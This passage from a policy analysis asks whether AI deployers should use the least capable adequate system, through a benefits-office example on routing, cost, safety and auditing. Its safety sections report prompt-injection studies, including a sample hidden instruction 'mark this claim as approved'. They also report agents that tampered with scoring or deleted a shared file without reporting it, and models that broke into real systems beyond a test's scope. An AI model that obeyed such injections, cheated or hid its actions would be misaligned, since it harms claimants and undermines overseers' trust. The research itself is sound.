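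The office doesn't have to use one system for everything. Suppose the small model reports how sure it is of each answer. The office lets it sort the 80,000 letters it is sure of and sends the other 20,000 to the frontier system. The accuracy of each system on each group would be:

| Letters | Small model | Frontier system | Routed arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 the small model is sure of | 98% | 98.75% | 98% (small model) |
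| 20,000 it is unsure of | 78% | 95% | 95% (frontier system) |
| All 100,000 | 94% | 98% | 97.4% |

Routing produces 2,600 errors, fewer than the mid-sized model's 3,000, and sends only a fifth of the letters to the frontier system. It misses the 97.5% standard by 100 letters. The office could meet the standard by sending the frontier system about 13,000 more letters, chosen at random from those on which the small model has high confidence. The standard would then determine how much the office uses the frontier system, rather than whether the office uses that system at all.

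If the standard is 95%, the mid-sized model and the routed arrangement both meet it. If the rule applies to whole systems, it requires the mid-sized model, because the routed arrangement includes a frontier system. If it applies to each request, it favors routing, because the small model handles most letters.

The purpose of the rule should settle whether to count requests or systems. Someone who wants to save electricity should count requests, since each one uses some. Someone who worries about what an outsider could do by misusing a frontier system should count systems, because the outsider needs to reach it only once. For example, an outsider could word a letter so that the small model is unsure of it and the letter goes to the frontier system. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) lists this kind of manipulation among the risks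 of routing.

The rule would be impossible to follow if it were applied literally to each request. The small model would have sorted 78% of the uncertain letters correctly, so the frontier system was unnecessary for 15,600 of the 20,000 it received. But nobody knows which 15,600 until someone has checked the answers. An inspector could therefore reasonably ask only whether the office has a sensible method for deciding which letters to send to the frontier system.

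That method has to distinguish easy requests from hard ones, and it may fail to do so even if its overall estimate of success is accurate. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which a cheap model is right 90% of the time, a frontier model is right 99% of the time, and the router can't tell which requests are harder. It predicts that the cheap model has a 90% chance of success on every request, which is accurate on average but doesn't help it decide which requests to send to the frontier model. To reach 98% overall, it has to send 88.9% of requests there. Even if the frontier model costs 25 times as much per request, routing saves only about a tenth of the cost of using that model for everything.

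### How much smaller models can do

The largest study of this question is *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 20 models that can run on a personal computer or workstation on about a million prompts. Half were real prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics. The best single model handled 71.3% of the prompts successfully, compared with 23.2% for the best comparable model of 2023.

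The abstract gives a higher figure, 88.7%, but reaching it requires somebody to pick the best of the 20-odd models for each question after seeing all the answers. The meaning of "successfully" also varied. For the ChatGPT prompts, another AI model judged whether the small model's answer was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model that was not the strongest available. The best small model passed this test on 88.9% of prompts. On the main set of reasoning problems, which had reference answers, the best small model got 64.9% right, compared with 82.9% for picking the best of three frontier models for each problem.

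Sorting and answering benefits letters is probably closer to the ChatGPT prompts than to graduate physics, and small models have improved since 2025. An office is therefore unlikely to need a frontier system for most of its letters. But the study tested mainly single questions with single answers, so it is much weaker evidence about an agent that works through a case file over many steps.

Estimates of what routing saves vary more:

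- *The Capability Frontier*, a paper from June 2026, calculates that an ideal router could match the best single model at 85% lower cost on average. An ideal router always knows which model to choose, so *The Capability Frontier* (2026) gives an upper limit.
- Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million questions, divided between four small models and Qwen3-235B. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut energy use by 64.3% and cost by 59%. In the simulation, every wrongly routed question went to the large model, so mistakes cost money but never produced a bad answer. Real routers also make the opposite mistake.
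- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested actual routing methods on the same questions. The best saving without losing accuracy, compared with using GPT-5 for everything, was 31.7%.

Li and colleagues found that several methods could not match GPT-5's accuracy at any price. OpenRouter, a commercial router, was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from a different set of models. Routers did worst when few models could answer. In a separate test with 20 small models, at most three models were right on each of 410 questions, and two of the leading routers picked one of those models only about a quarter of the time.

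The 31.7% figure is probably too low for an ordinary office. Li and colleagues left out tests that had become too easy for the leading models, so few of the remaining requests were the kind a small model handles well. Still, a regulator should not assume that routing saves 85%, or that an off-the-shelf router matches the accuracy of the best model.

### Cost and what a duty would add

Deployers already have a reason to use smaller models, which are much cheaper. Elbakoury and colleagues use illustrative prices in the range that vendors charged in September 2026. At those prices, a request of 600 tokens (pieces of words) with a 400-token reply costs $0.0006 on a small model, $0.006 on a mid-sized one and $0.015 on a frontier model. A company that sends 5% of its requests to the frontier model and the rest to the small one would pay about an eleventh of what it would pay to send them all to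 the frontier model.

Most of the saving can disappear if hard requests are also long ones. In another of their examples, a company sends 2% of its requests to the frontier model, and its bill should fall to about a seventeenth of what it was. If those requests are 100 times as long as the others, the bill falls only to about two-thirds.

For a company with billions of requests, even a third is a lot of money, and it will look for smaller models without any law. The benefits office is in a different position. Suppose each of its letters costs as much as the request above, and a clerk spends five minutes correcting each error, at $30 an hour. With routing, the office pays for the small model on all 100,000 letters and for the frontier system on 20,000 of them:

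| Arrangement | Price of the AI | Errors | Clerks' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | $60 | 6,000 | $15,000 | $15,060 |
| Mid-sized model | $600 | 3,000 | $7,500 | $8,100 |
| Routed | $360 | 2,600 | $6,500 | $6,860 |
| Frontier system | $1,500 | 2,000 | $5,000 | $6,500 |

The frontier system has the highest price but the lowest total cost. Under a 90% standard, a duty of capability minimization would make the office use the small model and spend $8,560 more a year, and claimants would have three times as many letters misfiled. To justify the duty, a legislator would need a reason other than the office's finances, such as pollution from generating the electricity or a danger to other people from the frontier system itself.

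A duty could add more where deployers have no financial reason to limit a system's capability. If the city pays a fixed fee per employee for its assistant, a clerk's request costs nothing extra, whichever model answers it. Permissions also have little effect on the price. Letting an agent read every case file costs about the same as letting it read one, and may save the office the trouble of setting up restrictions. Cost therefore gives the office little reason to limit tools, data or autonomy, the parts of capability an inspector can compare most easily.

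Cost can also push a deployer toward a model that is too small. A company that pays for the AI but not for its mistakes may choose a model that fails its customers, and would welcome a law that favored that choice. The adequacy requirement is meant to prevent this. In data protection, as Biega and colleagues note, adequacy can require an organization to collect more data, for example about groups that its records underrepresent. Similarly, a duty for AI would have to require a more capable system when the cheaper one is inadequate, and the deployer could not be the sole judge of adequacy.

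### Errors that an average hides

All the standards so far count every error equally. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that answers 99% of questions correctly. If the questions it gets wrong are the ones about whether two medicines are safe together, the model meets a target of 99% of frontier quality but gives a wrong answer to everyone who asks about a dangerous combination.

Measuring a system by the percentage of another system's score it achieves can also mislead. If a frontier model is 99% accurate, a system that achieves 95% of that score is 94.05% accurate. Its error rate is 5.95% instead of 1%, nearly six times as high.

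Suppose 500 of the office's 100,000 letters come from people about to lose their homes. Many don't use the word "eviction" and instead write something like "we have to be out by Friday". The small model files 200 of the 500 as changes of address with high confidence, so the router never sends them to the frontier system. The mid-sized model misfiles only 25. The routed arrangement still makes fewer errors overall, 2,600 against the mid-sized model's 3,000. But if the office counts each missed eviction letter as 20 ordinary errors, the totals become 6,400 for the routed arrangement and 3,475 for the mid-sized model.

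The obvious remedy is to set a separate minimum for each important group of letters, as Elbakoury and colleagues recommend. This follows the same logic as per-user minimization. It is hard to check, however, because a random sample of 1,000 letters would contain only about five from people facing eviction. To show with 95% confidence that a system misfiles fewer than 1% of these letters, the office would need to test about 300 of them and find no mistakes. That is more than half of a year's supply. Several offices could pool their old letters, or the office could have a clerk read any letter that mentions moving out.

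Whoever measures adequacy also has to know which groups to protect. Biega and colleagues found that some users lost much more than average when the system saw less of their data. They tried to predict who these users were from traits such as how many films they had rated, how popular those films were and how closely their tastes matched other people's, but in most tests these traits explained little of the difference. The benefits office can anticipate trouble with eviction letters because eviction is a familiar category. It may discover other groups only when claimants complain. It should therefore record which letters its clerks have to refile and look for patterns before it renews the contract.

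## Whether a less capable system is safer

The fifth premise of the rule is that less capability means less risk. Anyone who wants the benefits office to choose the weaker of two systems that meet its standard, for safety's sake, has to assume this. The argument for it is that a system can't do harm that it lacks the skill or the access to do. A keyword classifier can do little worse than put a letter in the wrong queue, which makes a claimant wait longer for an answer, whereas an agent that can change payments can stop somebody's rent money.

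### The case for the premise

Hacking is a clear example, because a model that can't break into a computer network can't help anyone else do it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated multi-stage attacks, where the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On another set of tests, success on the challenges rated hard rose from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved any in the top category. Someone who hijacked an office's AI system would get much more help from the newer model.

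Outside evaluators have applied the same reasoning to catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined that claim for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

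If limited capability keeps today's models from causing a catastrophe, each stronger model has less of that protection, and an office that stays with a weaker model keeps more of it. METR's later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

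This support for the rule has two limits. First, it depends on knowing what a model can do, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Second, Anthropic considers its customers' use unlikely to cause a catastrophe compared with its own internal use, so a duty that covered hospitals and benefits offices but not AI laboratories would miss most of this risk.

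### Cheating on ordinary tasks

A weak model can still misbehave within the limits of its abilities. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Each agent attempts 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

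OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Flash is Google's name for its smaller, cheaper models, so an office that chose Gemini 3.8 Flash for safety would have picked the agent that cheated almost 80 times as often.

That comparison doesn't isolate capability, however. OpenAI and Google train their models on different data, reward different behavior and put different amounts of effort into discouraging shortcuts. Any of these could account for the gap. Comparisons within one company remove some of the differences:

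- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, almost the same as GPT-6.2 Astra.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.
- Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, all far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The estimates are too rough to distinguish the two OpenAI models. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Newer models from Anthropic and Google appear to cheat less, but newer models are usually more capable and have also had more training against cheating.

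Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the same behavior in its hacking tests, which set rules about what the model may attack. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, three successive OpenAI models tested over 475 runs each. With that many runs, each figure could be off by about three percentage points, so the three models may well cheat equally often. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them.

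But the risk depends on how much harm the cheating does as well as how often it happens. AISI also warns that a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect. If two models cheat equally often and only one can break into the surrounding computer systems, the weaker one is safer. It is therefore more plausible that a less capable model does less harm when it cheats than that it cheats less often.

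### Instructions hidden in a letter

The benefits office reads letters from strangers, and some could contain a prompt injection, such as "mark this claim as approved". Researchers have tested such attacks many times since 2025.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to make 13 models do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user. *INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark of injections against agents, and *RIPA* (2026) tests robots controlled by a language model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against a larger and a smaller model from the same company.

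| Test | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.3% |
| *INFUSE* | GPT-5: 26.3% | GPT-5-Nano: 8.4% |
| *RIPA*, direct commands | Llama 3.3 70B: 100% | Llama 3 8B: 0% |
| *RIPA*, disguised commands | Llama 3.3 70B: 100% | Llama 3 8B: 100% |

The larger model did better in the contest and worse in the other two tests. Across all 13 models in the contest, the correlation between scores on hard science questions and vulnerability was −0.31. With so few models, this could easily be chance, and even if it is real, capability would account for only about a tenth of the variation in vulnerability. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

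The robot results provide little evidence about the effect of model size. The two Llama models come from different generations. The researchers also made every model give its single most likely answer each time, so running the same attack 100 times adds little information beyond the first run. The paper claims only that size alone doesn't make a model robust.

The *INFUSE* result gives more reason to doubt that a stronger model is safer. GPT-5 often treated a hidden instruction as a legitimate step in its task and carried it out. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the user might notice nothing wrong. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that this should be expected, because a model that is better at following instructions and using tools is also better at following an attacker's. The paper tested only one small model, though, and the contest results for the Claude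 models point the other way.

An attack on a small model may also fail because the model is too weak to carry it out. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested models on injections that people had placed in real web pages. The injections had the strongest effect on weaker models, but some low success rates came from models that failed before producing any usable answer. Such failures protect the office, but mostly with models it couldn't use anyway, because a model that can't read a long case file would also fail the office's adequacy test.

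The contest's organizers also chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work. One attack made an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. An assistant that sorts email has to be able to mark messages as read, so the office can't remove that skill by buying a smaller model. The same is true of any other skill its task requires.

Other results suggest that extra computation can help a model resist attacks. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator can turn this on or off. According to Cisco's *proprietary problems*, attacks spread over several messages succeeded less often against Grok 4.1 Fast when reasoning was on, by 44.83 percentage points. These attacks came from the user, not from hidden text, but the comparison was between two settings of the same model. In the contest's follow-up tests, Kimi K2 was also somewhat less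 vulnerable with reasoning on, at 30% against 35%. Under capability minimization, the office would have to turn reasoning off if the drafts were good enough without it.

Attacks can also target a model's reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the smallest model in each family best resisted harmful text that researchers had inserted directly into its reasoning. Someone writing to a benefits office normally can't insert text there.

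An office worried about hidden instructions should judge a model by how it performs under attack, because size is a poor guide to that. Switching to a weaker model may not block the attacks that beat the stronger one. The 44 contest attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

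### The harm of doing the job worse

A system can also harm people by doing too little, and there is good evidence of this from hospitals.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers when radiologists used AI, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each scan without it, and AI caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were also 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the trial is stronger evidence about detection than about what happens to the women later.

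The trial compared AI with no AI, not a large model with a small one. But the first step in capability minimization, at least as Ravindran and colleagues set it out, is to decide whether the job needs AI at all. If a hospital uses its radiologists' past record as the standard, 73.8% is adequate by definition, and under the rule the hospital should not buy the software. The past record looked like the least arbitrary standard for sorting letters, but using it here would leave those 67 cancers undetected at screening.

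A hospital could avoid this by setting its standard at 80%, but it would have to know beforehand that 80% was possible and raise the standard whenever a better system appeared. Otherwise the rule treats all performance above the standard as worthless. That may be reasonable for the tone of a letter, but not for finding cancer, where each additional percentage point means doctors find some patients' disease earlier.

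### Does less data mean less exposure?

A thief may be able to work out a missing record from the ones that remain, which weakens privacy law's parallel assumption that holding less data exposes people less.

In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) tested how far the assumption holds. They treated a dataset as a table with one row per person and one column per attribute, and looked for the fewest cells that could train a model nearly as accurate as one trained on the full table. One dataset held financial details of 11,162 bank customers, and another held 1,797 images of handwritten digits, with each pixel as an attribute.

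When the researchers kept only 18.75% of the bank data, the model's accuracy fell by 2%. There were also many ways to choose what to keep. They ran one method five times, keeping a quarter of the cells each time, and no two runs had more than about a quarter of their kept cells in common. So even for data, there is usually more than one minimal set.

They then attacked the reduced datasets in two ways. In a re-identification attack, the attacker already has a person's full record from somewhere else and tries to find the matching row. The attacker ranks all the rows from most to least likely, and the risk is

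re-identification risk = average of (1 ÷ rank of the correct row)

The risk is 1 if the correct row always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker guesses the deleted cells from patterns in similar public data, and the risk depends on how close the guesses are to the true values.

Both risks fell overall as the datasets shrank, but not in proportion to their size. For the digits, the re-identification risk was still close to 1 under most methods when only about 20% of the data was left, because the images had so many pixels that a fifth of them was enough to tell one image from another. Deleting columns hardly helped, because people could still be identified from the remaining ones. Deleting rows at random worked much better, because a person whose row is gone can't be re-identified. Reconstruction remained a significant risk even in the smallest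 datasets.

The re-identification test assumes an unusually well-informed attacker, so it probably overstates the danger in most data thefts. It still undermines the idea that an organization can measure its exposure by the amount of data it holds.

Ganesh and colleagues also tried a remedy. They gave each cell a score:

C = B + β × V

B is 1 if the original method would have kept the cell and 0 otherwise. V runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for attributes that reveal less, and β sets the weight of V. The cells with the lowest scores were then deleted. For the digits, a β of 1.5 cut the re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. A β of 3 did less well, but still better than ignoring privacy.

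Which data an organization removes matters more than how much it removes, as with the tools in Iyer and Babu's experiment. A rule that only counts items gives the organization no reason to remove the dangerous ones.

### Four kinds of harm

Whether a less capable system is safer depends on the kind of harm and on which part of its capability the office reduces. Breadth affects risk mostly through the dangerous skills that come with it, so the table lists breadth under skill.

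| Kind of harm | Less skill | Less autonomy | Less access to tools and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Usually more errors | Fewer, if people really check the work | Smaller damage, but more mistakes from missing facts |
| Misuse | Less, if the skill is one the attacker lacks | Somewhat less | Less |
| Misaligned action | Less damaging, but not clearly rarer | Less | Less |
| Concentration of power | Little effect | Less | Less |

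The premise that a less capable system is safer is weakest for error, the most common harm. A weaker model generally makes more mistakes, and so does one that can't see the payment record it is writing about. Having a clerk approve each draft helps only if the clerk has time to read it, and a clerk who has to approve 400 drafts a day has just over a minute for each.

A less capable system reduces misuse most when it lacks an ability that attackers couldn't easily get elsewhere. A fraudster who wants help from a frontier model can usually rent one, so the office adds little to the danger by using one too. Safeguards also affect misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, reports what it would cost to make four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under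 $300, while the attempts on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. A slightly weaker model with poor safeguards could easily be more dangerous on a public website than a stronger, well-protected one.

The evidence on misaligned action favors restricting access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In a separate test, the UK's AISI deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs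 and affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

A much weaker model might have failed to break in, but it would also have been useless for a test of hacking skill. Cutting the connection would have protected the outsiders without reducing the models' skill. All these tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the figures don't indicate how often such things happen in ordinary use.

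AI can concentrate power by letting a few people control many others with less need for anyone's cooperation. Suppose a mayor wants to suspend payments to people who have complained about the city. Today clerks would have to do it, and some might refuse or tell a journalist. An AI agent with permission to change payments removes that obstacle. Requiring a clerk to approve each suspension would preserve it. Making the agent less capable would hardly help, because a keyword search is enough to find letters that mention the mayor. A duty to use weaker models could even concentrate power further if it bound public offices and small firms but left AI developers free to use their strongest models.

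### Choosing the least risky adequate system

These differences suggest another rule, which is to choose the system with the lowest expected harm among those that meet the standard, counting harm from mistakes as well as from attacks and misbehavior. Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all such outcomes.

Suppose that 200 letters a year contain hidden instructions, and that the small model follows 5% of them and the frontier model 1%. If the system can change payments, each instruction it follows costs the office $2,000. If it can only draft replies, a clerk spends $10 worth of time catching each bad draft.

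| System | Successful attacks a year | Cost if it can change payments | Cost if it can only draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | $20,000 | $100 |
| Frontier model | 2 | $4,000 | $20 |

Capability minimization can't rank a small model that can change payments against a frontier model that can only draft. They can be ranked by expected harm, which in this example is $20,000 for the small model and $20 for the frontier model. Removing the payment tool reduces the expected harm by a factor of 200, while switching from the small model to the frontier model reduces it only by a factor of five.

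However, small changes in the estimates can reverse the result. Suppose someone argues that the frontier model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 billion. That adds $1,000 a year to its expected harm and makes the small model the safer choice for drafting. The office could not run a test that distinguishes a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. It would also make the estimates itself, so if it wanted the frontier model, it could find reasons to choose the lower figure.

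Like data minimization, the simpler rule has the further advantage that nobody has to foresee the harm. If an agency never keeps a record, nobody can use it in ways the agency didn't imagine when it designed its form. Similarly, an agent without a payment tool can't misuse one in a way the risk assessment missed. An inspector can also check whether a tool is switched on, but can't observe the probability of harm.

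"Least risky" describes the purpose of a safety rule better than "least capable" does, and it would let a hospital count missed cancers against the weaker system. But it is a worse instruction for an office, because it replaces a short comparison with a long argument about estimates. The law could combine the two standards by presuming that less access and less autonomy are safer, and letting the office rebut this with evidence about errors. It shouldn't presume that less skill is safer. Anyone who wants the office to use a less skilled model should have to identify a specific danger, such as help with hacking, and explain how somebody could get that help through the office's system.

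Privacy law already combines a simple limit with an assessment of risk. Article 5 of the GDPR limits the data a controller may hold, whether or not the extra data have been shown to be dangerous. Article 35 requires an impact assessment only where the processing is likely to create a high risk for people. A benefits office could likewise remove an unused payment tool without estimating its risk, and reserve risk assessment for choosing between models.

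## Proof and what auditors have been able to check

The sixth premise of capability minimization is that an outsider can check compliance. An inspector at the benefits office can see within minutes whether the drafting agent has a payment tool switched on, but would take much longer to find out whether the office needed a frontier model to write the drafts. In privacy law, regulators have relied mostly on written proof from the organizations themselves, while researchers have built programs that test what software does with data and permissions.

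### The file a controller has to keep

The GDPR's accountability principle requires controllers to demonstrate compliance, partly through specific documents. These include the impact assessment for high-risk processing and, under Article 30, a record of processing that lists the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients and, where possible, the dates for deletion. Article 37 requires public bodies and some companies to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors compliance and reports to top management, and whom the organization may not instruct on how to do that job.

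Of these documents, only the impact assessment has to include an argument that the processing is necessary. The Article 30 record lists the purpose and the data, but not why the purpose requires that data.

The ICO's AI audit toolkit describes the documentation an organization should have on data minimization. The organization should justify in its impact assessment any data it keeps, map where the system uses personal data, and log who reads or changes the data. It should also go through a checklist, which includes asking whether a postcode would produce the same result as a full address.

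That last item is an experiment that an auditor could repeat. The office could run a program that sorts claims by district, first with full addresses and then with postcodes alone. But the file might instead contain a statement that the office considered postcodes and found them inadequate, and the auditor could confirm only that somebody wrote it. A file also can't reveal an alternative that nobody considered, or prove that the system collects only the data on the list.

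### The 2003 federal review

Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), spent two years checking how federal agencies complied with the Privacy Act. *Privacy Act* (2003) covers 25 departments and agencies. GAO sent them one questionnaire about their general practices and another about 204 systems of records, most of them picked at random from a list of 3,637. Agencies answered for 197 of the systems.

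| Requirement | Reported compliance |
|---|---|
| Published a rule explaining any exemption from the Act | 100% of systems |
| Had procedures to keep data accurate and relevant when making decisions about people | 95% of systems |
| Published a notice describing the system | 89% of systems |
| Could account for all disclosures outside the agency | 86% of systems |
| Reviewed whether routine uses were still compatible with the original purpose | 82% of systems |
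| Checked that data were accurate and relevant before sending them to a nonfederal organization | 71% of systems |
| Had a written procedure for deciding whether a new system needed the personal data | 17 of 25 agencies |

Most of the percentages could be off by up to ten points. The last row comes closest to measuring necessity, but it only shows whether an agency had a written procedure. An agency could therefore count as compliant while ignoring its procedure, or as noncompliant even though its staff argued over every question on a form, because they never wrote down how they did it.

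Some of the procedures did work. The Social Security Administration decided not to copy two outside files because it needed only a small share of the records, and the Defense Department eliminated a database about dependents. Earlier, in 1998, President Clinton had ordered agencies to review their own systems, and the 72 that reported back deleted 288 systems of records they no longer needed and found 131 they had never properly identified. So organizations can find a good deal of excess when ordered to look, though nobody outside the agencies had detected it in the preceding two decades.

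Agencies supplied nearly all the answers in the 2003 review themselves. To check them, GAO took a random 20% of the responses about general practices and 10% of those about individual systems, and asked officials for documents or a fuller explanation. It also looked up the notices that agencies said they had published. These checks couldn't catch problems the agencies didn't know about. Agencies reported no unauthorized access to the sampled systems, but for an estimated 21% of systems they had no means of detecting it.

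Privacy officials from 24 of the agencies met to discuss the results. They blamed weak leadership from the White House budget office, OMB, which had one person working full time on the Act. They also said their own managers gave the Act low priority and staff lacked training. OMB objected that GAO had treated every provision as equally important to privacy. This criticism of the scores is fair, since publishing a notice and collecting only what is needed protect people to very different degrees. GAO replied that Congress had enacted all the provisions.

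A review of capability minimization could easily have the same result. The auditors would report that 17 of 25 agencies had a written policy for choosing AI models, but they would still have little idea whether any agency had bought a more capable model than it needed.

### Unused permissions and unnecessary ones

Android phone apps are easier to check because they have to declare their permissions, such as access to the camera or contact list, in a form that a program can read. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) presented a tool that compared the permissions an app requested with those its code could use.

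The researchers first had to find out which operations required which permissions, because Android's documentation gave this information for only 78 operations. They modified Android to record every permission check, ran automated tests on most of its functions, and found 1,259 operations that required permission. Their tool then analyzed each app's code, listed the operations it called, and worked out the largest set of permissions the app might need. It counted any other permission the app requested as unnecessary.

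The researchers sampled 940 apps. They examined 40 by hand and confirmed 39 of the 42 unnecessary permissions that the tool had reported, an error rate of 7%. The tool flagged 323 of the other 900 apps (35.8%), most of them for a single unnecessary permission. Developers seemed to request too much more often out of confusion than greed. Of the apps that requested the camera without needing it, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had permission. But developers also had a reason to ask for too much, because an update that required new permissions would not install automatically.

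Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, ran a broader automated check on 9,875 apps with at least ten million downloads each. In 7,548 of them, about 76%, they found at least one possible sign of poor data minimization, such as an unnecessary permission request, a function that may collect too much, or a careless setting for handling data. The newer check covers much more than unused permissions, so this result isn't good evidence that developers have become worse since 2011. The researchers also had three language models and an AI coding tool write code for 30 common situations in Android apps. Each produced between 46 and 59 instances of risky data handling. When the instructions included 31 coding guidelines specific enough for a program to check, the number fell to zero.

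An app can use a permission without needing it, though. A flashlight app that sends the phone's location to advertisers uses the location permission, so a check for unused permissions would miss it. In *Bad Diagnosis*, Myers, De Carli and colleagues (2026) looked for unneeded permissions in about 10,000 health apps. They trained a language model to predict from an app's Google Play description which permissions its functions would justify, then compared the prediction with what the app requested. By this measure, 69% of the apps requested at least one permission that their stated purpose didn't justify. One fitness tracker with more than 163 million downloads requested access to contacts and call logs.

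| Study | Apps checked | Permissions compared with | Share with at least one too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues | 900 | The app's code | 36% |
| Liao and Xing | 9,875 | The app's code | 20% |
| Myers and colleagues | About 10,000 health apps | The app's description | 69% |

The last figure is the most relevant to necessity and also the easiest for a developer to manipulate. Myers and colleagues point out that Android can't verify that permissions fit an app's function, so they had to rely on the developer's description. If the fitness company added "compare your steps with your contacts" to its description, the same request for contacts would probably pass. Some of the 69% may also be apps whose descriptions leave out a legitimate feature.

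Cloud software has the same excess on a larger scale. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 "serverless" applications, small programs that a cloud company runs on demand. Developers had granted them 538,390 permissions, but tracing what the programs did with an automated tool showed that they required 1,896. Much of the excess came from wildcards, single lines of configuration that permit every operation of one kind. An office in a hurry could give an AI agent access to "all case-file functions" in the same way, and an auditor could find the line with a simple search.

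### Testing a model from outside

A prediction model doesn't come with a list of the data it needs. In 2021, Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella, in *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance*, proposed a test for an auditor who can send cases to a model and read its predictions but knows nothing else about it. The auditor replaces one input, such as the postcode, with the same constant value for everybody, and counts how many predictions change:

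β(j, b) = probability that a prediction changes when constant b replaces input j

The auditor looks for the lowest β across all inputs and constants. If it is at least 1%, replacing any input with any constant changes at least 1% of predictions, and the model satisfies data minimization "at level 1%". Suppose the office uses a model to predict which claims are urgent. If the auditor gives every claimant the same postcode and only 4 predictions in 1,000 change, the postcode fails the 1% test.

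Trying every constant on every case takes too many queries, more than 14 million for one of the models in the paper. The auditor can save most of them as follows:

1. Begin with a rough guess about β for each pair of input and constant.
2. Choose the pair that currently seems most likely to fall below 1%, test it on a random case, and update the estimate. After S predictions have changed and F have not, the estimate follows a standard probability curve, Beta(S + ½, F + ½).
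3. For each pair, calculate the probability that β is below 1%. If these probabilities add up to 5% or less, pass the model with 95% confidence.
4. If the probability for any single pair reaches 95%, fail the model. Otherwise, keep testing.

Rastegarpanah and colleagues tried several versions of this on models that recognized handwritten digits, predicted people's incomes from census data and ranked applicants to nursery schools. The methods reached the same result as a full check with less than 5% of the queries. When the researchers added an input that the income model collected but did not use, every method detected it in all 20 trials.

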